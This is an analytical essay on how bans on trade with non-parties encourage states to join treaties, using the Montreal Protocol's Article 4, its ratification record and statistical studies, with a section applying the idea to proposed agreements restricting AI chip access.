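# Trade Restrictions on Non-Parties as a Way to Bring States into a Treaty

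## Free riding on treaties and the idea of penalising those who stay out

A non-party trade restriction is a treaty rule under which the states bound by the treaty, called Parties, bar or limit trade in certain goods or services with other states, called non-parties. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, whose Parties may not trade ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, also have such rules. Drafters write these rules partly to close loopholes, but economists have taken more interest in the possibility that a state facing the loss of its trade may decide to join. Whether this works, and whether it could work for an agreement on advanced AI, depends first on why states stay out of treaties.

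### Why a state stays out of a treaty it wants others to keep

No state has to join a treaty, and a member can usually leave by giving notice. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Helionor de Anzizu, 2023) gives the usual legal rule that a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent, and that consent must be in writing if it creates a duty. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), traces most of the trouble with treaties on shared resources to this freedom to stay out or leave. Inside a country, a court can enforce a contract against someone who has come to regret it, but no authority above states can do the same with a treaty.

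Free riding hardly matters for many treaties. A state that refuses to join a trade agreement forgoes the lower tariffs, because members can reserve them for one another. Free riding is a problem when a treaty provides a global public good, a benefit that every state enjoys whether or not it helped to provide it. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats the ozone layer as the classic case. Nobody can exclude a country from the layer's protection against ultraviolet light, and one country's protection doesn't reduce another's. A tonne of ozone-depleting gas also does the same damage wherever it is released.

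Suppose that ten countries share the ozone layer and that each can clean up its own industry for $4 billion. Each clean-up is worth $1 billion to every one of the ten, including the country that pays for it. If all ten clean up, each receives $10 billion in benefits and ends $6 billion ahead. But a country that abstains while the other nine clean up gains $9 billion. If no other country cleans up, it loses $3 billion by going ahead alone and breaks even by abstaining. A government that considers only its own accounts is therefore $3 billion better off abstaining, whatever the others do. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody cleans up, and each country forgoes the $6 billion it could have had.

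Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated. Free riding means enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others. The abstaining country in the example may still care about the ozone layer and sincerely want the other nine to keep the treaty.

Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target domestically, but none did. Global emissions had risen by 32 per cent by 2004.

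The number of states outside a treaty can understate or overstate free riding. Nearly every state joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. States free rode there by agreeing to a treaty that required too little. Some states stay out of a treaty because they place little value on the good in question or cannot afford their share, rather than to free ride. Barrett argues in his 1999 article that sanctions are morally acceptable against free riders, but not against states simply for staying out. He thinks the money the Montreal Protocol offered to poor countries helped make its threat against outsiders fair.

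### How a trade ban changes the choice

The Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989, phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. *Article 4*, in the current wording published by the UN Environment Programme, requires each party to ban trade in these chemicals with non-parties, both imports and exports. The protocol was the first environmental treaty that every state ratified.

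Trade can be used to put pressure on countries because it takes place between pairs of them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that this makes cooperation on trade much easier to sustain than cooperation on a public good. A country can respond to one partner's tariff with a tariff on that partner alone, but it cannot exclude any country from the benefits of protecting the ozone layer. Linking the two lets countries use some of the enforcement already available in trade to sustain cooperation on the public good.

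Suppose that each of the ten countries earns $1 billion from its trade with each of the other nine in CFCs and the goods that contain them, and that treaty members cut off this trade with non-members. When nobody has joined yet, the ban makes joining even less attractive, because the lone member would lose all nine trading partners as well as paying its net $3 billion for the clean-up. When three other countries have joined, staying out is still better by a wide margin, because an outsider loses only those three partners, while joining would mean losing the six countries still outside and paying for the clean-up.

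As membership grows, staying out costs a country more and joining costs it less, because the members' market expands while the outsiders' market shrinks. With six other countries inside, the two choices cost the same. With seven, staying out costs $7 billion in lost trade and joining costs $5 billion, so the eighth country joins, and the last two have even stronger reasons to follow. The tipping point in this example is therefore six other members, above which a state does better by joining.

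The trade ban turns the decision to join from a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what enough of the others do. This game has two stable outcomes, one in which no country joins because none wants to go first, and one in which every country joins and none wants to leave, since a country that left would save $3 billion but lose $9 billion. Barrett calls the situation confusing because the decision to participate resembles a coordination game while the underlying problem is still a prisoners' dilemma. The temptation to free ride remains, and without the ban each country would again choose to do nothing and save $3 billion.

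The OECD report calls the same mechanism in the ozone treaty an "accelerator factor". As more countries joined, the market among non-parties shrank, which gave the remaining countries a bigger incentive to join. India is the usual example. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from Inside Climate News, reports that India had planned to expand its production of CFCs but joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank. India had also secured a promise of payments towards the cost of giving up the chemicals, so the shrinking market may not have been its only reason for joining.

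A trade ban brings outsiders into the treaty only if the trade they would lose is worth more than what they save by staying out. If each partner's trade in the example were worth $200 million instead of $1 billion, an outsider facing nine members would lose $1.8 billion and still save $3 billion. Even a strict ban would then fail, because there would be no tipping point at any level of membership. The same happens if outsiders can make the goods themselves or buy them from one another at little extra cost.

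A tipping point helps only if enough states ratify to reach it. A government that ratifies early takes on the clean-up and loses trade, with no assurance that others will follow. Many treaties address this with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a stated number or share of states has ratified it. If the number in the example is eight, an early ratifier risks nothing, because its obligations begin only when there are seven other members, and at that point it is better off inside the treaty. On Barrett and Dannenberg's reading, the drafters of the Montreal Protocol chose its threshold for entry into force with the tipping point in mind.

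The participation clause does little without the penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases also made its limits conditional on ratification by a substantial number of countries, and Barrett's 2008 article finds that this hardly changed what governments did. Such a clause has little effect because it only protects a country from being bound alone. In the example, any country whose ratification is not needed to reach the threshold still saves its $3 billion by staying out.

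### Joining, leakage and punishment

People often defend trade restrictions in treaties for different purposes, and a rule that serves one purpose well may do little for another.

One purpose of trade restrictions is to stop leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from members to non-members because the members restrict it. If half the world stops making CFCs, a factory in the other half has fewer competitors and more customers, and some manufacturers may move there. The members then bear the cost of the treaty while the damage continues elsewhere. A trade restriction can prevent this by closing the members' markets to the relocated factories. For greenhouse gases, economists have proposed border tax adjustments, under which an importer pays a charge for the emissions from making a product and an exporter gets a rebate. Barrett observes that such a charge, even if customs officers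 could calculate it correctly, would only put producers on an equal footing, and the outside state could still free ride.

A trade restriction meant to make states join a treaty can exceed any harm done by an outsider's exports, because its purpose is to coerce. A border charge works each time an importer pays it, whereas the ideal threat against non-parties never has to be carried out, because every state joins. This makes the effect of such threats hard to study, because a perfectly effective threat and an irrelevant one would leave much the same record, with hardly any embargoes in it.

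The two purposes reinforce each other. In Barrett's 1999 account, outsiders could believe the Montreal Protocol's threat to cut off trade mainly because members feared leakage. By cutting off trade with a non-party, members also protected their own industries and the treaty's results.

Trade restrictions can also punish members who break the rules. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they violated its rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones would have taken effect. The European Union was threatening a fellow member, and neither side considered leaving the organisation.

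Neither punishing members that breach a treaty nor penalising states that stay out works for long without the other. If only outsiders are penalised, a government can avoid the penalty by ratifying and then ignoring its obligations. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. If only members are punished, a government can withdraw. Barrett argues that keeping states in is harder than making them comply. The largest breach worth worrying about is a member behaving as if it had never joined, and a treaty that can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter that can deter lesser breaches with smaller penalties. On this reasoning, the effect on joining matters most, and figures on leakage or compliance are only indirect evidence of it.

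### Why the question has come up for AI

Some researchers want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips, the advanced processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run their models. Countries outside the coalition could continue development, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that advocates such a halt, argues that the coalition should offer members access to its computing power and deny chips to everyone else, partly to reduce free riding. The notes to *Article VI* of a draft treaty, published on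 the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise present access to AI chips as an incentive to join, since members could buy them under monitoring and non-parties could not.

The proposal has some plausibility because so few firms make the chips. According to the same notes, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires. In the ten-country example every member added equally to the penalty, but with chips a handful of states could impose most of it as soon as they signed, so which states joined would matter more than how many.

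AI is harder than ozone in another respect. A small country that kept making CFCs would have slowed the recovery of the ozone layer a little, but the MIRI team believes that a single reckless AI project outside the agreement could be enough for catastrophe. If that is right, nearly universal membership may not be enough. Denying chips to non-members would then be useful even if it never persuaded anyone to join, because a state without chips cannot easily train a dangerous model.

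It is unclear how much the Montreal precedent proves. When states joined that treaty, it was offering poor countries money, substitutes for CFCs were getting cheaper, and DuPont, the leading American producer, stood to gain from selling replacements. According to the OECD report, the effects of these incentives cannot be separated. Did the ban bring in states that would otherwise have stayed out, and can statistics show it? Does the tipping point still exist when economies are unequal and can retaliate, and do people get past it when they make the choices themselves? Would members give up profitable sales to carry out the threat? And would a state that cannot buy AI chips join the agreement, or start making its own?

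## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties and the order in which states joined

Nearly all of the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties are in Article 4, and the original ones took effect in stages during the early 1990s. Researchers can therefore check which states joined before and after each restriction began, and what else had changed by then. The Centre for International Law in Singapore publishes the treaty with its later amendments as the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

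### What Article 4 forbids

Annex A of the protocol lists five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used mostly to put out fires. Every Party had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990, and exports to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Non-parties that made CFCs therefore lost customers when the import ban began, but a country with no CFC factory of its own could stay outside the treaty until the end of 1992 without losing its suppliers.

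An accounting rule in Article 3 reinforces the export ban. The protocol limits each Party's consumption as well as its production, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Since 1993 a Party has not been allowed to subtract its exports to non-parties, so any CFCs it sent to one would count toward its own consumption limit. Barrett thinks the limit on consumption helped reduce leakage and so encouraged states to join.

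The Parties also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs or halons from non-parties. They adopted a list of these products in Nairobi on 21 June 1991. It covers air conditioners for vehicles and buildings, refrigerators and freezers, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which manufacturers turn into foam. Each Party that had not objected to the list had to ban the imports within a year of the list taking effect. Exports of these products to non-parties remained legal.

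A further ban would have covered products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The Parties had until 1 January 1994 to decide whether this was feasible. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, an index of their decisions, they took up the question at their fifth meeting, in 1993. Barrett reports that experts found the ban impracticable and that the Parties never adopted it. He adds that they turned out not to need it, but a government deciding in 1989 or 1991 whether to join could not have known that. If its country exported electronics, it had to consider that it might lose much of that market.

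Article 4 also requires each Party to discourage, as far as practicable, exports to non-parties of the technology for making and using the chemicals. This rule is much weaker than the bans. A Party also may not give new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting plants or equipment that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Without these rules, the export ban might have backfired, because a country that could no longer buy CFCs abroad would have had a reason to build its own factory.

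A non-party can avoid the trade bans if a meeting of the Parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and if it has submitted data showing this. Such a state has to cut its own use of CFCs and refuse to trade in them with other non-parties, so it saves nothing by staying outside, and other non-parties cannot use it to get around the bans.

The treaty could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if it had received at least eleven ratifications by then, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Its Parties would therefore make up most of the world market whenever the treaty began, and a non-party that made CFCs would lose access to most potential customers as soon as the import ban took effect.

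### How the ban extends to new chemicals

The Parties have added several groups of chemicals since 1987. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that the Parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against. But adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state could therefore belong to the protocol and refuse the limits on any chemical added later.

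Article 4 closes this gap by defining a non-party separately for each chemical. A state that has not agreed to the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it is a Party for all the others. Argentina, for example, joined the protocol in September 1990, three months after a meeting in London adopted an amendment covering carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs. The Dutch government's record of that amendment, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, shows that Argentina did not accept it until 4 December 1992. Until then it was a Party for the original CFCs and a non-party for the chemicals added in London. The bans on trade in those chemicals did not begin until a year after the relevant provisions came into force, which gave such states some time to accept the amendment.

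Most of them took years to catch up. DeSombre counted 170 Parties to the protocol in September 1999, but only 136 to the London Amendment and 99 to the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The Copenhagen Amendment added the pesticide methyl bromide and HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs and had replaced them in many uses. A ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties began on 1 January 2004. The United Nations treaty office's entry for the Copenhagen Amendment, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, now lists 197 Parties.

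The most recent addition is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force on 1 January 2019. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties needed seventy and starts on 1 January 2033. A state can ratify the Kigali Amendment only if it has already accepted the previous amendment, adopted in Beijing in 1999, or accepts it at the same time.

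On the day the Kigali Amendment entered into force, Cooling Post's *Global HFC phase-down enters into force* reported that 65 Parties had ratified it. The United States and China, the largest producers and consumers of HFCs, had not yet ratified but have since done so. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 Parties had ratified the amendment by 18 November 2026. Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not.

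These 176 ratified more than six years before any non-party could lose its trade in HFCs. Perhaps governments were anticipating a distant but certain penalty. But the amendment also provided money for developing countries, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note, lists $18.7 million to help 141 of them ratify and prepare. The first stage of the plans for cutting HFCs, approved in 91 countries, adds $171.8 million. If many of the 22 join in 2031 or 2032, that will be better evidence of the ban's effect than the ratifications so far.

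### What the negotiators wanted

The protocol's negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the trade ban. Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules in the 1990s, found that some of them thought the main aim was to get as many states as possible to join. Others thought the aim was to stop CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty, and that higher membership was a side effect.

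Article 4 has provisions that suit each aim. The import ban is enough to deter a manufacturer from moving abroad to supply its old customers. The exemption for states that comply without joining also makes most sense as protection against leakage, since a producer trying to escape the limits gains nothing by moving to a state that meets them all. The export ban is harder to explain this way, because refusing to sell CFCs to a country with no factory does little to keep factories at home. But it reduces CFC use there and gives the country a strong reason to join.

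The negotiators' aims alone cannot show whether the ban worked. Whether they wrote it to protect industry or to persuade governments to ratify, it could have succeeded or failed at persuading them.

### When states joined

The Dutch government's list of the Parties, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, gives the date on which each deposited its ratification or accession. Since the treaty came into force, a state has become a Party ninety days after that deposit. The table gives both dates for some of the larger producers and importers of CFCs.

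| State | Deposited | Became a Party | CFC supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 31 March 1988 | 1 January 1989 | Producer |
| United States | 21 April 1988 | 1 January 1989 | Producer |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 10 November 1988 | 1 January 1989 | Producer |
| Venezuela | 6 February 1989 | 7 May 1989 | Producer |
| Thailand | 7 July 1989 | 5 October 1989 | Importer |
| Malaysia | 29 August 1989 | 27 November 1989 | Importer |
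| Brazil | 19 March 1990 | 17 June 1990 | Producer |
| Argentina | 18 September 1990 | 17 December 1990 | Producer |
| China | 14 June 1991 | 12 September 1991 | Producer |
| Turkey | 20 September 1991 | 19 December 1991 | Importer |
| South Korea | 27 February 1992 | 27 May 1992 | Producer |
| India | 19 June 1992 | 17 September 1992 | Producer |
| Indonesia | 26 June 1992 | 24 September 1992 | Importer |
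| Pakistan | 18 December 1992 | 18 March 1993 | Importer |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 March 1993 | 30 May 1993 | Importer |
| Vietnam | 26 January 1994 | 26 April 1994 | Importer |

The full list has 30 entries for 1988, including the European Community, 22 for 1989, 14 for 1990 and 9 for 1991. The number then rose to 23 in 1992 and 34 in 1993, before falling to 15 in 1994. Accessions slowed for three years and recovered only as the export ban approached. If a shrinking market outside the treaty had been the only influence, they should have sped up as membership grew.

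DeSombre's article makes the fullest case that money mattered more than trade, but some of its dates do not match this record. She places the London negotiations that created the fund for developing countries in 1989, but they took place on 27–29 June 1990. China joined nearly a year later, not "immediately" afterwards. She is right that India joined in 1992, but Brazil, which she also places in that year, had joined in March 1990, three months before the London meeting. She may have used the date on which Brazil accepted the London Amendment, which states could do long after joining the Protocol. Argentina, for example, did so more than two years later. The error affects her argument because Brazil was a producer and joined before the Parties had created the fund.

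### The threat of exclusion

Barrett regards the trade restriction as the main incentive for states to join and comply with the protocol. In his account, the threat was enough, and the Parties never had to carry it out.

There is a strong case that the trade ban helped bring states into the protocol. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam factories worldwide depended on CFCs. By the end of 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan, Russia, China and India had all joined, so a country outside the treaty had few places left to buy or sell CFCs. A Party may leave on a year's notice once it has been under the protocol's limits for four years, but the Dutch list records no withdrawals. This is so even though the Parties turned the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs for rich countries into a complete phase-out by 1996.

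Barrett goes too far, however, in writing that the restrictions "have not been imposed". The import ban had been in force for between twenty months and almost three years by the time China, India and South Korea became parties. When the export ban began in January 1993, about half of today's members had yet to join. The list has 102 instruments deposited after 1992, six of them from successor states such as Slovakia. The bans legally applied to these countries unless the Parties had exempted them. But every producer in the table had joined by January 1993, and the states that faced the export ban mostly had small economies.

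DeSombre's evidence on smuggling gives some idea of how well governments could enforce such bans. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods, and the industry estimated that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. Much of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from a United States tax on CFCs, which began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and had reached $5.35 by 1995. Adapting a car's air conditioner to a substitute, meanwhile, cost between $200 and $800. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal, or declared that a shipment was in transit to another country and then kept it.

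The smuggled CFCs that DeSombre traces came through Russia, Mexico and Canada, all Parties, so the smugglers were evading the phase-out and the tax, not the ban on trade with non-parties. But the same methods would have worked for shipments to or from a non-party. Garages in a non-party could probably have found some CFCs at a higher price. A large factory would have had more trouble, because smuggled CFCs were often impure and industrial users avoided them.

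### Paying developing countries to join

DeSombre agrees that the trade ban gave importers a reason to join, since membership was the obvious way to keep their supplies. She doubts that it could do the same for China and India, which could make CFCs themselves. If these countries had stayed out, they could also have supplied other non-parties, which might have created a separate trading bloc where the ban had little effect. Forecasts at the time put the two countries' share of world CFC consumption at a third by 2008.

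The first attempt to attract developing countries was to let those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the Annex A chemicals per person wait ten years before complying with the limits. DeSombre argues that neither this nor the trade ban was enough, because the original treaty acknowledged that poor countries would need money and technology but did not specify how they would get them.

The London Amendment of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund. Article 10 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires rich Parties to pay for "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs that developing Parties incur in meeting the protocol's limits. Developing countries hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and a vote needs a two-thirds majority overall as well as a majority among both developing and developed countries. A developing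 country can notify the other Parties that it cannot meet its obligations because the promised help has not arrived. The Parties must then discuss the matter at a meeting before starting proceedings against it.

Joining cost a country such as China little at first. It did not have to freeze its CFC consumption until July 1999, and it could expect others to pay for much of the cost after that. The Fund is therefore a good explanation for why China and India joined when they did, having stayed out for more than two years after the treaty came into force. The trade ban also had a much smaller cost to outweigh than in the previous section's ten-country example, where each country had to pay for its own clean-up straight away.

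One drawback of the offer was that a producer could expand before the freeze, raising the level at which its consumption would later be frozen, and still expect the Fund to pay for closing its factories. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The committee ended such claims and also refused to pay for plants built after August 1995. By 1999 China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons, so for nearly a decade its membership had done little to reduce production.

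The money was modest for a programme covering most of the world. Contributions totalled $847 million by early 1999, according to DeSombre, and $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Parties agreed in November 2026 on a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new.

The Fund and the ban may also have reinforced each other. Once the Fund had brought China and India into the treaty, importers could no longer count on them as suppliers outside it, so the export ban became a more serious threat to other countries that had not joined. Barrett lists the Fund among the reasons for the protocol's success, so he and DeSombre disagree mainly about which incentive mattered more, and for which countries.

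### Substitutes and American industry

American companies had their own reasons to want a treaty. The United States had restricted some uses of CFCs before any international rules existed, and its producers expected stricter laws. DeSombre writes that DuPont and the main industry association supported international controls during the negotiations. They wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs, and a company that developed a substitute would gain a worldwide market for it.

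The substitutes for CFCs were not ready before the treaty. DuPont stopped looking for further substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during the negotiations. That year the industry association still said it foresaw no fully satisfactory alternatives. In 1988 DuPont and the telephone company AT&T announced competitively priced ones for electronics, food packaging and other uses, and more followed in the early 1990s. DeSombre argues that the treaty led to these products by guaranteeing a market for them, without which companies would not have thought them worth developing.

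Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. In the United States the tax on CFCs made up much of the difference, and most rich countries completed their phase-out ahead of schedule. In developing countries CFCs remained cheap and easy to make. Substitutes therefore help explain why the United States supported the treaty and why rich countries moved so fast, but in 1991 they still gave China and India little reason to give up CFCs without being paid.

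### Which accessions each explanation fits

The trade ban probably had little effect on the first ratifications. The United States, Japan and the members of the European Community made up much of the market that non-parties stood to lose access to, and they ratified more than a year before the import ban began. Industrial interests and concern about the ozone layer explain their decisions better. The participation clause probably also encouraged them to ratify.

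Mexico, the first state to ratify, does not fit any of the explanations well. It produced its own CFCs and had no specific promise of money. DeSombre mentions that Mexico and Venezuela later tried to phase out CFCs on the rich countries' timetable, so their governments may have expected the change to be cheap.

Another 28 states joined between the start of 1989 and the London meeting in June 1990. Most were developing countries, among them Malaysia, Thailand, Tunisia, Ghana and Sri Lanka. They are the best evidence that the trade ban brought states in, because they joined before the Multilateral Fund existed and most of them had to import their CFCs. Brazil is especially strong evidence because it produced CFCs and still joined before the Fund was set up. However, governments may have guessed that money was coming, and the ten-year delay was already available. They might also have joined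 for the sake of their reputation alone.

China and India fit DeSombre's account best, but the dates they joined do not rule out an effect of the trade restrictions. China joined on 14 June 1991, a week before the Parties adopted the list of products, including refrigerators, that they would refuse to import from non-parties. India joined three and a half months before the export ban began. Both countries made their own CFCs, so that ban could not have cut off their supply. But self-supply did not protect their exports, and India was losing the export market it had planned for.

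DeSombre does not discuss South Korea, which joined in February 1992. It exported many cars, refrigerators and electronics, so both the ban on products containing CFCs and the ban then under discussion on products made with them would have threatened far more of its trade than the ban on the chemicals themselves. Exclusion from trade seems the more likely reason it joined, though the dates alone cannot prove this.

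In the almost two years between the London meeting and India's accession, only 19 states joined besides India. Another 54 joined in the following eighteen months, five of them successor states. This increase would fit with the importers having waited to see whether China and India would stay outside as suppliers. But the export ban also began in the middle of those eighteen months, the Copenhagen meeting made the Fund permanent in November 1992, and substitutes were spreading. The dates alone cannot show how much each change contributed, so researchers have turned to statistical comparisons between countries.

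The last accessions show that neither incentive had much effect in some places. The export ban had been in force for seven years when Angola joined in 2000 and for fifteen when Iraq joined in 2008, and both could have applied for money from the Fund much earlier. War is a more plausible reason for the delay than any calculation about CFCs.

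## Statistical studies of why states ratified the Montreal Protocol

Thailand joined the Montreal Protocol on 7 July 1989 and Malaysia on 29 August. Malaysia may have joined partly because Thailand had, since it would now lose some of its trade with Thailand by staying out. The two countries could also have decided independently, because both imported CFCs, knew that the Parties' import ban would start in January, and had access to the same research on the ozone layer.

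Economists call joining a strategic complement if it becomes more attractive to each state as more states join, and a strategic substitute if it becomes less attractive. A ban on trade with non-parties should make joining a complement. Free riding tends to make it a substitute, because a state that can count on others to protect the ozone layer has less reason to pay to protect it. If states were only reacting to the same news or the same offer of money, joining would be neither, even if they all joined within months of each other.

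To tell these apart, researchers use the fact that states have different partners. They count the foreign ratifications that came before each state's decision and give more weight to those of its close partners. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa of statistical work on environmental treaties, lists bilateral trade, distance, diplomatic ties and GDP among the weights in use. If shared news were the only explanation, a state whose main trading partners had joined would be no more likely to join than a similar state whose partners had not. Similar states are hard to find, because trading partners are often neighbours with similar incomes and interests. Partners can also influence each other, so researchers typically use past ratifications to predict later ones.

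### Wagner's estimate from ratification dates

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled the protocol as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join. The net benefit of membership rises over time, so the main question for a government is when to join. Other states' decisions can affect this timing. Benefits that members provide only to one another, such as access to their markets, give a government a reason to join sooner, while benefits that also reach outsiders, such as a thicker ozone layer, give it a reason to wait.

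Both effects were present in the Montreal Protocol, and Wagner used the dates on which states ratified to estimate which was stronger. States' decisions to join are on balance complements if ratification by a state's partners leads it to ratify sooner, after controlling for its own characteristics, and substitutes if it leads the state to ratify later.

Wagner found strong complementarity between states' decisions to ratify. According to Bellelli and colleagues, this shortened the time states took to ratify by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. Wagner traced the effect to three main sources: economic dependence on other members, harm to a state's reputation and its dealings on other issues, and a sense of fairness. Economic dependence had the largest effect. Trade relationships accounted for an 11 per cent reduction, or about 190 days if 208 days is 12 per cent.

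Estimates like these depend on counterfactual experiments, in which a researcher removes one mechanism from the fitted model and calculates when states would have ratified without it. The effects of the separate mechanisms may not add up to their combined effect, because one state's earlier ratification leads other states to ratify earlier too.

Six months is a modest effect for what Barrett regards as the main incentive to join. But this is an average, and the ban could have made no difference to the United States while bringing an importing country in several years early. The model is also better suited to measuring delay than to finding out whether a state would have stayed out permanently, because it assumes that membership becomes more attractive over time with or without a ban. Barrett claims that many states would have gone on free riding without the ban. Since every state eventually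 joined, the ratification dates are not a direct test of that claim.

### Why an earlier study found little influence

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, studied whether states had ratified, rather than when. They used a probit model, which assumes that a state ratifies if its unobserved net benefit is above zero. An ordinary probit treats states' decisions as independent, but they used a correlated probit, which allows the decisions to depend on one another, so that they could test whether states influenced each other. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, but found only weak evidence of influence.

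The absence of free riding could mean that the trade ban worked by making free riding unprofitable, as intended, or that states were never tempted to free ride. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, give some support to the second possibility. They found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interests without cooperating. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. This fits the first states to ratify, which did so before the ban could reduce any country's trade, but it is little evidence about those that joined in 1992 and 1993.

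The weak evidence of influence is a bigger problem for the ban, which can build pressure only if states respond to each other's decisions. But an effect of the size Wagner found would be easy to miss in data that record only whether a state had ratified by a given date. By the end of 1990 the protocol had 66 Parties, of which only about eight had joined in the previous 208 days. If every Party had ratified 208 days later, the record of who was in the treaty on 31 December would have changed for only about eight states, although the ratification dates would have changed for all 66.

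The choice of date also matters because a test that used only decisions made before the export ban began in 1993 might show little influence even if the ban later had a large effect. The measure of trade ties can also change the result. Total trade is a reasonable measure of what South Korea, an exporter of refrigerators and electronics, stood to lose, but it would greatly overstate the loss for a country that exported mainly oil. Wagner's result is the better evidence on whether states influenced each other, because it uses more of the information in the record.

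### Whether the influence came from the ban

States also seem to follow one another into treaties that have no trade ban. In a study of 258 environmental agreements, Bellelli and colleagues estimated that a state's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. They also cite Sauquet's finding that ties with trading partners weakened the incentive to free ride on the Kyoto Protocol, which had no ban on trade with non-parties. Governments may copy their partners or want to please them. Some of the 11 per cent that Wagner attributes to trade relationships could therefore have arisen without Article 4.

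Neumayer's comparison of six treaties, summarised in the same survey, supports the opposite conclusion. It covered 175 countries, and three of the treaties restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. How much a country imported and exported helped to predict whether it took part in these three, but had no statistically significant effect for the Kyoto Protocol, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms.

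That is the pattern one would expect if trade restrictions gave trading countries a special reason to join. But six treaties is a very small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Neumayer also measured how much a country traded, whereas Sauquet looked at its ties to particular partners, so both could be right. Most likely, trade ties have some influence on ratification even without a trade restriction, and a restriction adds to it. We don't know how much the restrictions in the Montreal Protocol added.

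Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extended the structural approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Like Wagner, they estimated a dynamic model from ratification dates, but their model also lets states leave a treaty. It allows for differences between countries and for each country's uncertainty about how much it will gain when others ratify. The option to leave matters because a state that joined to avoid a penalty might withdraw if the penalty lapsed, although no state has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. In their counterfactual experiments, rules that strengthen complementarity can bring all states into a treaty sooner. A trade ban could be such a rule, so the results support the reasoning behind Article 4, but they do not establish what Article 4 itself achieved.

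### Trade agreements that require compliance with the protocol

*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) identifies 44 regional trade agreements that require their members to comply with the Montreal Protocol or to control ozone-depleting chemicals. The first two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, came into force in 1994. Such a clause makes commercial sense because two countries gain less from lowering their tariffs if the protocol still forbids some of the trade between them. It also puts far more trade at risk than the protocol's own ban, since a country that breaks a trade agreement may face retaliation against any of its exports.

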